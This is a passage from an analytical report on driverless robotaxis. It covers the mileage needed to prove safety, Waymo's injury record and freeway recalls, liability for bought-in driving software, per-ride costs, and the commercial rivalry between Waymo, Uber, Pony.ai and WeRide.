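The United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). A driverless fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the required distance to 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for the first half, which would lower the distance to 268 million.

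Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far. That would show only that the cars are no worse than the average human driver, and the average includes drunk drivers. Showing that they cause half as many deaths would take twice the distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on about 96 deaths.

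Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock report that human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving just under four million miles without an injury, and could estimate its own rate to within 20 percent after about 125 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 would almost be enough for the test on deaths if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash. By about 127 million miles they had been in two, though Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either, Zipper reports. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this rate per mile is higher than the national average. But with only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about a sixth of the national average to five times that average.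 The comparison is also a little unfair to Waymo, because one of the crashes involved seven cars and Raifman's calculation attributes all of it to Waymo, while the national rate spreads each crash over the miles of every vehicle involved.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks a clear comparison of deaths will take about two billion miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At its pace in early 2026, it would reach two billion in nine or ten years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

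Nobody has this proof, and regulators have let driverless cars onto the road without it, so the burden on a newcomer is lighter than the arithmetic implies. A hundred robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover five million miles, enough for a first serious analysis of injuries. Deciding to remove the human driver in the first place is harder, because the firm has no driverless miles yet and must rely on simulations and supervised driving.

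### Waymo's record

Waymo counts every crash in which somebody reported an injury, whoever was at fault, using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It compares these with police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Because people don't report every crash to the police, Waymo assumes 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

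On this basis, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo had about 182, or 82 percent fewer. It had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

The injury estimate holds up well under different assumptions. Without the correction for missing reports, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. With 182 crashes, chance is unlikely to have moved the result by more than a few percentage points. The reduction is especially large at junctions, where there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles, against an expected 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 percent, possibly because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

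These are the injury crashes per million miles in each area:

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate doesn't vary much, so most of the variation in the last column comes from the human drivers. A carmaker comparing two driving systems should therefore look at the rates themselves and be wary of a headline percentage.

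Koopman objects that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and Waymo had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, a comparison that needs no correction for missing reports. Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. But a study of 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re led with Waymo, found that Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92 percent fewer than all drivers.

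Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that he had yet to see an unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Six months later, IIHS produced an independent analysis. Its researchers took the crash reports companies had filed for 2021 to 2024, removed about a quarter as duplicates or not real crashes, and kept those an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

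The agreement on injuries is reassuring, but the city results are less consistent. IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. These figures differ from Waymo's partly because IIHS included crashes without injuries, and perhaps also because Waymo gives extra weight to busy districts.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that outsiders don't know how much the remote staff contribute to safety. Waymo points to an outside audit of its remote assistance. The staff's contribution matters to a carmaker thinking of buying a driving system, because if part of the safety comes from trained people in a control room, the carmaker has to buy or build the control room too.

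### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo ran into trouble on freeways, but its figures cover only surface streets. It says it has too few freeway miles for a proper comparison.

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

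Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a fix.

The second recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

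Some of these faults have been hard to fix. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because they had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It also changed its software in late 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the change worked, because most of the violations happened afterwards. Two federal agencies are separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

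None of this contradicts the injury record. Nobody publishes how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so it is hard to say whether 11 incidents in six weeks is a lot, but the DMV acted without that comparison. Construction workers have good reason to object to a car that drives into their closure, whatever its record elsewhere. A firm can be much safer than human drivers overall and still lose access to an important kind of road because of one recurring mistake.

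That weakens the idea that the leader's record protects it. Waymo's rivals get some time to catch up on freeways, but a newcomer with the same fault and no long record would probably get less patience.

### What have the others published?

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Zoox or Tesla. IIHS found ten crashes involving Zoox vehicles that were serious enough to count, compared with 89 for Waymo. Zoox's lower count could mean that its vehicles are safer, or only that they drove much less.

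*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports. Because mileage data are missing, it compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. This can show that a company has an unusually large share of rear-end crashes, but not whether it has too many of them or very few crashes of other types.

Tesla publishes how far its cars go between collisions while Full Self-Driving is on. But a human supervises those cars, so the figures measure the software and the driver together, and a buyer can't use them to judge how the software would do alone.

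The federal investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, won't supply the missing record either. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns how Tesla concluded that the car meets federal safety standards, and how far it relied on deciding that some of them don't apply. DaSilva (2026) reports in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that Tesla believes the rules on manual controls don't cover the Cybercab.

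This risk comes from building an unusual car, so a firm can avoid it by putting driving software into an ordinary one. Zoox, whose vehicle also lacks a steering wheel, had a similar dispute with NHTSA that ended in August 2025 with an exemption for demonstration rides.

Chinese operators publish impressive-sounding totals that are hard to use. Baidu, which runs one of the largest Chinese robotaxi services, said in November 2025 that an airbag had gone off about once every ten million kilometres, or 0.16 times per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 counting only airbags in its own cars, and 0.29 counting those in any vehicle in the crash. Baidu's rate is therefore about three times Waymo's or just over half of it, depending on which airbags Baidu counted. Differences in cities, speeds and other drivers also complicate the comparison.

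The last step to driverless operation has clearly reduced the number of competitors, since GM, Ford, Volkswagen's partner Argo and Uber all gave up on it. But Zoox, Tesla and several Chinese firms, like Waymo, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so driverless systems may already have several sellers. The public can't tell whether any of the others is close to Waymo in safety, because almost all the evidence on quality comes from Waymo.

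### Can a carmaker buy the proof?

A carmaker that buys a driverless system would also like to rely on the system's safety record, but how much of that record still applies depends on what changes.

Moving to a new city seems to be the easiest change. Waymo's injury rates in the table all lie between 0.52 and 0.86, though human rates in the same places differ more than threefold. But none of the cities gets much snow, so a buyer in Minneapolis or Oslo can't use these rates to predict how the cars would do in winter. Waymo had more trouble moving to freeways, even though it was using its own software in its own cars.

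Adapting a driverless system to a new vehicle is probably harder than adapting it to a new city, because the new vehicle has different cameras and brakes. The supplier can reuse its simulator, its test scenarios and much of its safety case, but has to redo the parts that depend on the car. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Waymo assesses each new combination of hardware and software before releasing it.

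Waymo's driving record combines many software versions. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since the new version might be much worse than the old one.

Suppose a fleet that drives half a million miles a day gets a major update every month. Each version would drive about 15 million miles. Human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet as good as Waymo's would have about ten, so the operator could tell within weeks if a new version were as bad as a human driver. A rival with 100 cars would drive about 400,000 miles a month. Human drivers would have one or two injury crashes over that distance, and about a fifth of the time they'd have none, so a month without one would be little evidence that the rival's new version was safer than a human driver.

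This is an advantage of size, but a supplier can have it as easily as a firm that builds everything. Ten operators with 1,000 similar cars each could learn about an update together if they shared their crash data. Such sharing is one of the better reasons for a small operator to buy its technology from a supplier.

Insurers have to put a price on the same uncertainty. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* deals with driverless cars that move into conditions where they have little experience. Credibility weighting is an old insurance method for combining a customer's own record with a broader average:

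expected rate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × broader average

The weight *Z* runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the record becomes longer and more relevant. Say a supplier's cars have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and the broader average is 3.8. Using invented weights, an insurer might set *Z* at 0.8 for the same car in a similar city and expect 1.3 crashes per million miles. For a new van in a snowy city, it might set *Z* at 0.3 and expect 2.9. The supplier's record would provide only part of the evidence for the van, so the buyer would pay more than twice as much for injury cover until the van had driven enough to build its own record.

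### Who pays when the software was bought?

In most American states, someone injured by a defective product can sue the firm that sold it, the firm that assembled it and the maker of the faulty part. A carmaker that buys its driving software can therefore still be sued, but it can make the supplier promise to reimburse it.

Laws elsewhere are starting to make a specific firm responsible, as China's draft traffic law does for Level 3. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires a company, either the carmaker or the software developer, to be responsible for how each approved self-driving car behaves. A revised European Union directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a victim will be able to claim from the software's maker as well as from the carmaker.

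Waymo buys its cars from carmakers, but Waymo itself filed the November recalls in the United States because the fault was in its driving system. If a carmaker instead sold a car under its own name with a supplier's driving system, customers and regulators would probably go to the carmaker first.

A supplier can keep a promise of reimbursement only if it has the money. Wayve or Momenta could pay for an ordinary crash, but perhaps not for a fault that injured people in several countries before anyone found it. A careful buyer would therefore also ask the supplier to carry insurance.

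Compensation may also be the smaller part of the loss after a crash. Zipper reports that Cruise paid roughly $10 million to the pedestrian its car dragged. GM had spent about a thousand times that on the business before closing it. The crash was not the only reason for the closure, but no ordinary supplier contract would have covered a loss of that size. A supplier could reimburse Mercedes for repairs and legal costs, but Mercedes could still lose its reputation for safety.

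A firm that builds its own system bears all these costs itself, but it can find out what went wrong without asking anyone's permission. A buyer should insist on the same access before signing, including the recordings and the software version from every serious crash. Otherwise it may have to explain to a regulator a decision made by a neural network it isn't allowed to examine.

### One fault in every car

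Cars that run the same software share its mistakes, which is why each of Waymo's recalls covered the whole fleet, including both generations of its hardware. By contrast, when a human driver misreads an officer's signal, other drivers don't become more likely to do the same.

Sharing software also has a large benefit. Waymo corrected the fault with hand signals in every car before it filed the recall, without any garage visits. If ten brands had used that software, one collision would have improved the driving of all ten. Teaching ten million human drivers the same lesson would take years, and many wouldn't change how they drive.

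But a quick update helps only if it works. Waymo quickly sent its cars an update meant to correct their behaviour around school buses, but the violations continued. It had no fix for closed freeway lanes, so it withdrew its whole fleet from freeways. If Waymo had been supplying five other robotaxi companies, all six might have lost their freeway rides in the same week.

Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance in any year of a fault so bad that its cars must stop for a month. If one supplier drives every robotaxi in a city, the city has a 5 percent chance each year of losing all of them at once. With ten equal suppliers whose faults are independent, the chance that at least one has to stop is 40 percent, but each fault stops only a tenth of the cars. The average number of lost rides is the same, but a city can easily do without a tenth of its robotaxis for a month, while losing all of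 them could strand people who had sold their cars.

The assumption that suppliers are independent is generous, because those that start from the same downloadable model or use the same simulator may share blind spots. Each of the ten suppliers also has to find its own faults, and the smaller ones will take longer.

A firm that builds its own self-driving software can still have a fault that affects all its cars. Waymo uses its own software and had to stop everywhere. A ride-hailing company with cars from several unrelated suppliers is better protected than Waymo against a shared fault, though it may have to accept that some suppliers are less safe.

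### Would a passenger notice?

No passenger could tell from experience that a rival's robotaxis were twice as dangerous as Waymo's. If someone took 200 rides a year, averaging five miles each, their car would have an injury crash about once in 1,500 years at Waymo's rate and about once in 750 years at the rival's.

Passengers notice hard braking, hesitation at junctions and videos of robotaxis making obvious mistakes, but these are poor guides to the risk of injury. An overly cautious car might annoy people without hurting anyone. Many San Franciscans pay more for a Waymo than for a ride with a human driver, but Zipper attributes this to comfort, privacy and a pleasant trip. The premium is therefore weak evidence that people pay for safety.

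Insurers can see the difference because they handle thousands of claims, but it may not be worth much to them. If an average injury crash costs $50,000, the expected cost of injury crashes on a five-mile ride would be about 94 cents with a human driver, 17 cents with Waymo and 34 cents with the rival that is twice as dangerous. Replacing the human driver with Waymo would save about 77 cents a ride, while choosing Waymo over the rival would save about 17 cents.

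The rival could easily make that up elsewhere. If it spent $10,000 less on sensors for a car that lasts 250,000 miles, it would save 20 cents per five-mile ride. It could then charge slightly less than Waymo and earn the same profit, even if it injured twice as many people.

Regulators can change how much an operator gains from being safer than its rivals. If they set a minimum standard and treat all systems that meet it the same, operators will have little financial reason to go far beyond it, and buyers may well choose among the approved systems on price. If they require each operator to publish its miles and crashes, and give the safest ones access to more roads, a better record will be worth paying for. American regulators have done neither consistently. For now, an operator's strongest reason to be safer than its rivals is probably the fear of failing as Cruise did.

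## Where does the money go in the first robotaxi services?

A robotaxi fare has to pay for the car, the people who clean and charge it, the driving software, and the app that found the passenger. If most of the profit goes to the layer that is hardest to replace, as it did in PCs, the first services should provide early evidence of which layer that is. There is no profit to divide yet. Pony.ai and WeRide, two Chinese robotaxi developers that publish their accounts, both lose money, and Waymo almost certainly does too. But the fleets are now large enough for a rough estimate of what a ride costs, and the companies have started to fight over who gets the customer.

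### Six fleets

| Service | Robotaxis | Where | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 (November 2026) | 14 or 15 US cities | Over 500,000 a week (November 2026) |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | No recent total | 30 cities, including tests (October 2026) | About 240,000 a week (third quarter of 2025) |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (September 2026) | China's largest cities; Zagreb | No comparable figure |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 (October 2026) | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi, Dubai and others | No comparable figure |
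| Tesla | About 25 unsupervised (spring 2026), plus Cybercabs since September | Texas | No comparable figure |
| Zoox | 332 covered by a recall in December 2025 | Las Vegas, San Francisco | No comparable figure |

Waymo's total comes from its November recalls. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, counts 15 by late October. Several of these services are tiny. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg figures of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver.

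Baidu's Apollo Go gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, according to China Daily. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that a year later, Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in a quarter. Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone, so it is probably the larger service.

Pony.ai's results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), give a target of 3,500 robotaxis by the end of the year. WeRide's figure comes from 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). Both figures are fleet totals, and some of the cars may still carry safety staff.

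The size of Tesla's fleet is the hardest to determine. Molla's *Uber has some autonomous ride-hailing lessons for Tesla* put it at roughly 500 in early 2026, but that included Bay Area cars supervised by a human driver. Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* counted about 25 cars without supervision a few months later. Tesla has since started carrying passengers in Cybercabs. The federal inquiry's estimate of 1,000 Cybercabs covers vehicles Tesla has built, so it doesn't show how many are carrying passengers.

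### Has Waymo stalled?

Waymo gave 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in late March 2026. It wanted to reach a million by the end of the year. To do so, it had to grow about 8 percent a month, only slightly faster than the 6.5 percent it had averaged over the previous 11 months. But on 17 November, a Waymo spokesperson still described the weekly total as "over half a million".

FutureSearch thinks this figure is out of date and estimates the true number of rides at 550,000 to 700,000 a week. Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by late November, and its fleet grew by 16 percent between June and November.

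The top of that range looks too high. Waymo has to report its rides to California's utilities regulator, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that it gave about 357,000 a week there in September. This was a record, but only 8 percent above the previous peak of about 330,000 in April. If California accounted for 330,000 of the 500,000 weekly rides in the spring, other states accounted for about 170,000. Rides in those states would have had to double by the autumn for the total to reach 700,000, but grow by only 14 percent for it to reach 550,000. So the public figure probably lags somewhat, but growth has slowed in Waymo's biggest market.

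The rise in mileage is misleading because Waymo's cars drive so many miles without passengers. Between the second and third quarters, the company's mileage in California rose by 18 percent while its rides fell by 3 percent. The share of miles without passengers rose from 41.1 percent to 47.9 percent.

Part of the slowdown came from Waymo staying off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose by 24 percent in September. In November the state barred it from freeways again.

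Waymo also has too few cars for a million rides a week. Each of its 4,488 cars would have to give 32 rides a day, twice the current average. But a shortage of cars can't explain why its California cars were driving empty more often. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars to prepare new areas. Waymo may well have had too many cars in California over the summer and too few in its newer cities.

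### What one ride costs

Dividing 500,000 weekly rides among about 4,000 cars, a convenient round figure for the autumn, gives 18 rides per car per day. If a car lasts five years, its cost per ride is

price of car ÷ (18 × 365 × 5) = price of car ÷ 32,850

A $100,000 car costs about $3.00 a ride, and a $40,000 car about $1.20. Sacra's *Waymo*, an analysts' profile of the company, estimates that each fully equipped robotaxi costs $80,000 or more. At that price, the car would cost at least $2.40 a ride.

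The other costs are harder to find, so most of the table below rests on assumptions. California's figures help with distance, showing that Waymo's cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride but carried the average passenger only 4.25 miles.

| Cost per ride | $100,000 car | $40,000 car | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $3.00 | $1.20 | Five years at 18 rides a day |
| Cleaning, charging and depot | $2.20 | $2.20 | Assumes $40 per car per day |
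| Electricity | $0.80 | $0.80 | Assumes 10 cents a mile |
| Repairs and tyres | $0.65 | $0.65 | Assumes 8 cents a mile |
| Insurance | $0.60 | $0.60 | Assumes $4,000 per car per year |
| Remote help | $0.25 | $0.25 | About 4 stops per 100 rides; assumes $6 each |
| Total | $7.50 | $5.70 | |

The insurance figure is based on a ratio from China. Pony.ai says insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about half in 2025. If an American taxi costs $10,000 a year to insure, the same ratio gives $4,000 for a robotaxi.

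Remote help turns out to be surprisingly cheap. Waymo's remote team dealt with 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter. If each one takes three minutes of a worker's time at $40 an hour, the work itself costs $2. The table triples this, because staff must also be waiting when a car gets stuck. Even if the true cost were twice as high again, it would add only 25 cents to a ride. (This may miss questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving.)

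The table leaves out interest, customer support, payment fees and the cost of starting service in a new city. Interest at 8 percent on a $100,000 car loan would add about 75 cents a ride. The assumption that the car lasts five years is also demanding, since it would have driven about 270,000 miles by then.

The number of rides each car gives a day matters more than the car's price. At 12 rides a day instead of 18, the car and depot together would cost $7.80 a ride instead of $5.20. That $2.60 increase is more than the $1.80 a ride saved by replacing a $100,000 car with a $40,000 one. Waymo's cars are probably busier in California than elsewhere. Bloomberg's breakdown gives San Francisco and Los Angeles at least 2,100 cars, so Californian cars averaged at most 24 rides a day in September. If the national total was only a little over 500,000 rides a week, cars elsewhere averaged roughly 12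 a day.

### Who benefits from cheaper cars?

Robotaxi hardware is getting cheaper for several companies. Waymo's target cost for the driving hardware on its latest robotaxi, the Ojai, is less than $20,000, not counting the vehicle, which Zeekr builds. *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* reports a 70 percent cut in the cost of parts for Pony.ai's driving kit. Morgan Stanley expects the parts for a complete Chinese robotaxi to cost $35,000 to $40,000 in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *China’s lower tech costs poised to accelerate global robotaxi market*). An operator would pay more than that, because the price would also include assembly and the manufacturer's profit.

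A cheaper car saves a modest share of the fare in America. Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $284 million a year at the end of 2025 and $355 million in February 2026. Given the weekly rides reported around each date, that is between $12 and $17 a ride. At $15 a ride, cutting the price of the car from $100,000 to $40,000 saves 12 percent of the fare.

In China, the price of the car can decide whether a service works at all. Pony.ai announced in November 2025 that its newest cars were covering their own costs in Guangzhou, with net revenue of 299 yuan (about $42) per car per day. The cars were averaging about 23 orders a day, according to Particle News, so each order brought in about $1.80. At that rate of use, a $40,000 car costs about 95 cents a ride, more than half of that revenue. A $100,000 car would cost $2.40 a ride, and the service would lose money even before paying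 for electricity.

### A profitable car and an unprofitable company

Pony.ai based its claim that its Guangzhou cars cover their costs on two weeks of commercial service. It has since made the same claim for Shenzhen, and WeRide says its Guangzhou cars now cover their costs too. These claims are about "unit economics", the income and costs of running one more car. They leave out head-office research and, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), the cost of starting up in new cities and expanding abroad.

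They leave out most of the money. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai had revenue of $44.6 million, of which $17.8 million came from robotaxis, including sales of cars to partners. It spent $60.1 million on research and development and made an operating loss of $68.7 million. Some of that research was for its trucks, but if robotaxis had to cover all of it, each car would have to contribute about $236 a day, more than five times what the Guangzhou cars were taking in.

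WeRide also spent more on research (465 million yuan) than it earned in revenue (322 million yuan, or $48 million). Its robotaxi revenue passed 100 million yuan for the first time, and more than nine-tenths of that came from outside China, although its Middle Eastern fleet has only about 600 vehicles. Foreign revenue can include fees and equipment as well as fares, so comparing it with fleet size gives only a rough picture. Still, the comparison helps explain why Chinese developers with many cars at home are so keen on Abu Dhabi, London and Zagreb.

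Alphabet, which owns Google and most of Waymo, doesn't publish Waymo's accounts separately. In 2025 Rubenfeld, in *How Uber’s AV Strategy Could Fail*, estimated that Waymo was losing about $2 billion a year. On the figures above, a $15 ride in a $100,000 car leaves $7.50 towards everything else, and 26 million rides a year would bring in about $195 million. To cover another $2 billion, Waymo would need to add about 5 million rides a week, ten times as many as it gives now. With $40,000 cars it would need about 4 million. (Some of the $2 billion probably went on cars and depots, so the research bill alone may be smaller.)

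So about half of a Waymo fare goes on running the car, and the other half covers a small part of the company's very large spending on research and expansion. Investors pay the rest. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* announced that the company had raised $16 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion. Alphabet put in most of the money, alongside Dragoneer, DST Global, Sequoia and others. The valuation was about 355 times Sacra's estimate of annual revenue, far too high for an ordinary taxi company. Investors must expect either that few rivals will ever match Waymo's driving, or that Waymo will have won the customers by the time they do. A partner at Sequoia pointed to Waymo's "compounding data advantage", although the experiments on adding data give only limited support for that.

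Pony.ai's partners buy and run the robotaxis, and pay Pony.ai a licence fee for as long as the cars are in service, according to 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*. If this works, Pony.ai will be a supplier with a steady income from software. For now, much of its growth comes from delivering cars. Product sales rose from 39 to 47 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and they will stop rising if partners don't order again. 杨 writes that Uber and others have committed to more than 4,000 cars, but Pony.ai says in its own filing that the 4,000 are under negotiation.

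### Uber's case for a shared network

Uber wants robotaxis from as many developers as possible on its app. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Uber planned to offer them in 28 cities by 2028. In the United States, it offered Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, Avride's in Dallas and Motional's in Las Vegas. Lucid cars with Nuro's software were due to follow in the San Francisco Bay Area. Abroad, Uber relies mostly on Chinese developers. WeRide is its largest autonomous partner outside the United States, and Pony.ai plans to put more than 2,000 cars in five European cities with Uber.

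Uber's argument starts from the fact that people want far more rides on a Friday evening than on a Tuesday morning. A company that owns only robotaxis must either buy enough for Friday and leave many idle on Tuesday, or keep customers waiting on Friday. Uber can run robotaxis all week and add human drivers when it gets busy.

Suppose a car is needed only for the evening rush and gives six rides a day. In the table, a $100,000 car and its depot cost about $94 a day, or nearly $16 a ride. That is more than the $15 fare, even before electricity and insurance. A human driver who logs on for the evening costs Uber nothing for the rest of the day, so Uber is right about the peaks, at least when the cars are expensive.

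But Uber's best argument for mixing robotaxis with human drivers weakens as cars get cheaper. With a $40,000 car, the same six rides would each cost about $10.30 for the car and depot and $3.50 for everything else, which includes insurance spread over fewer rides. The owner would still make about $1.20 a ride, even though the car stood idle most of the day. Falling hardware costs do help Uber by lowering fares.

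Uber's evidence comes from Austin and Atlanta. In February 2026 it said that robotaxis there made 30 percent more trips per day than those on robotaxi-only services, and that customers waited 25 percent less, according to Axios. It's unclear which services Uber used for comparison, but they are very unlikely to have included Waymo's Californian fleet as it was in September. Cars in that fleet gave 24 rides a day, and 30 percent more would be about 31. If the 500 or so cars in Austin and Atlanta were that busy, they would provide about three-quarters of Waymo's rides outside California, leaving very little for Phoenix, which has as many cars.

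Even if the 30 percent is right, it may not be enough. Let *n* be the rides a car gives each day on its owner's app, *p* the fare, *v* the costs that rise with each ride, *F* the daily cost of the car, depot and insurance, and *t* Uber's share of the fare. The owner's daily margin is

own app: n(p − v) − F

Uber: 1.3n(p(1 − t) − v) − F

On its own app, the owner would make about $134 a day from 18 rides at a $15 fare, after $1.70 in costs per ride and $105 a day for the car, depot and insurance. With Uber taking 20 percent, the owner would make about $136, because the extra trips slightly more than cover the commission. At 21 percent, it would make less than on its own app. These figures leave out the cost of running the app. If support and advertising came to $1 a ride, Uber could take about 25 percent before the owner would do better alone.

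A 20 percent commission would be $3 a ride, as much as the $100,000 car itself costs per ride. A company that has spent billions developing self-driving technology would understandably rather not pay that to the company that takes the booking.

### Why Waymo is leaving anyway

Waymo has been moving away from Uber since 2025 and has added no city to Uber's app since Atlanta that June. In 2026 the two ended a three-year pilot in Phoenix (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*). In July, Waymo told Uber that it would open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber will then be free to offer rival robotaxis in both cities, and Uber's shares fell by more than 4 percent on the news (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). The contract should still run until May 2028 (Huang, 2026, *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle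 intensifies*).

The companies have quarrelled about the service too. According to a Financial Times report summarised in IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), Waymo complained about how Uber routed and cleaned its cars, and Uber complained about limits on how it could deploy them. When a group of Waymos got lost in Atlanta in May, people familiar with the matter blamed Uber's routing. A practical drawback of splitting the layers between firms is that each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

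Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called booking through Uber a "crapshoot" because customers who want a Waymo may get a human driver instead. Uber sees this mix of robotaxis and human drivers as the point of the service. The risk for Waymo is that if customers ask for "an Uber" and are happy with whatever arrives, Uber could easily send them a competitor's car next year.

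Tesla has never offered its robotaxis through another company. On its July 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked whether it might work with ride-hailing companies to keep its cars busier. Elon Musk replied that Tesla expected its robotaxi business to be "vertically integrated", like everything else it does, according to MBI Deep Dives' *The Fleet Owners' Push for Aggregating Demand*.

MBI Deep Dives also discusses an academic model in which it makes sense to own enough cars for steady demand and bring in outside cars for the peaks. That supports Uber, but the model is worrying for Uber's suppliers because the platform that matches riders with cars keeps nearly all the profit, and the outside owners earn just enough to make taking part worthwhile. This shows why Waymo, Tesla and Uber each want to be the platform. The model has only one platform, though, so it can't show what happens when they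 compete for the same riders.

Waymo shares some parts of its business with other companies. It hires Moove to charge and maintain cars in some cities, and has agreed to offer rides through Lyft in Nashville, where it has only about 100 cars. An existing app can find riders quickly in a new city where Waymo has few cars and no reputation, and Waymo can stop using the app later, as it is doing in Austin.

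Uber may get help from legislators. It has been lobbying for rules that favour "hybrid" networks of human drivers and robotaxis, and argues that these would protect drivers from a sudden loss of work. It estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers. In New Jersey it proposed that humans should provide at least 85 percent of a platform's trips during a three-year pilot. Waymo would then have to join an app like Uber's or hire thousands of drivers. Waymo has supported high licence fees for new robotaxi operators, which would keep out the small developers that Uber needs, so each company seems to want a law that would limit competition in its own part of the business.

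### What happens to fares when services compete?

If self-driving technology were already a commodity, a second robotaxi service in a city should push fares down. There is little sign of this yet, though the evidence is limited.

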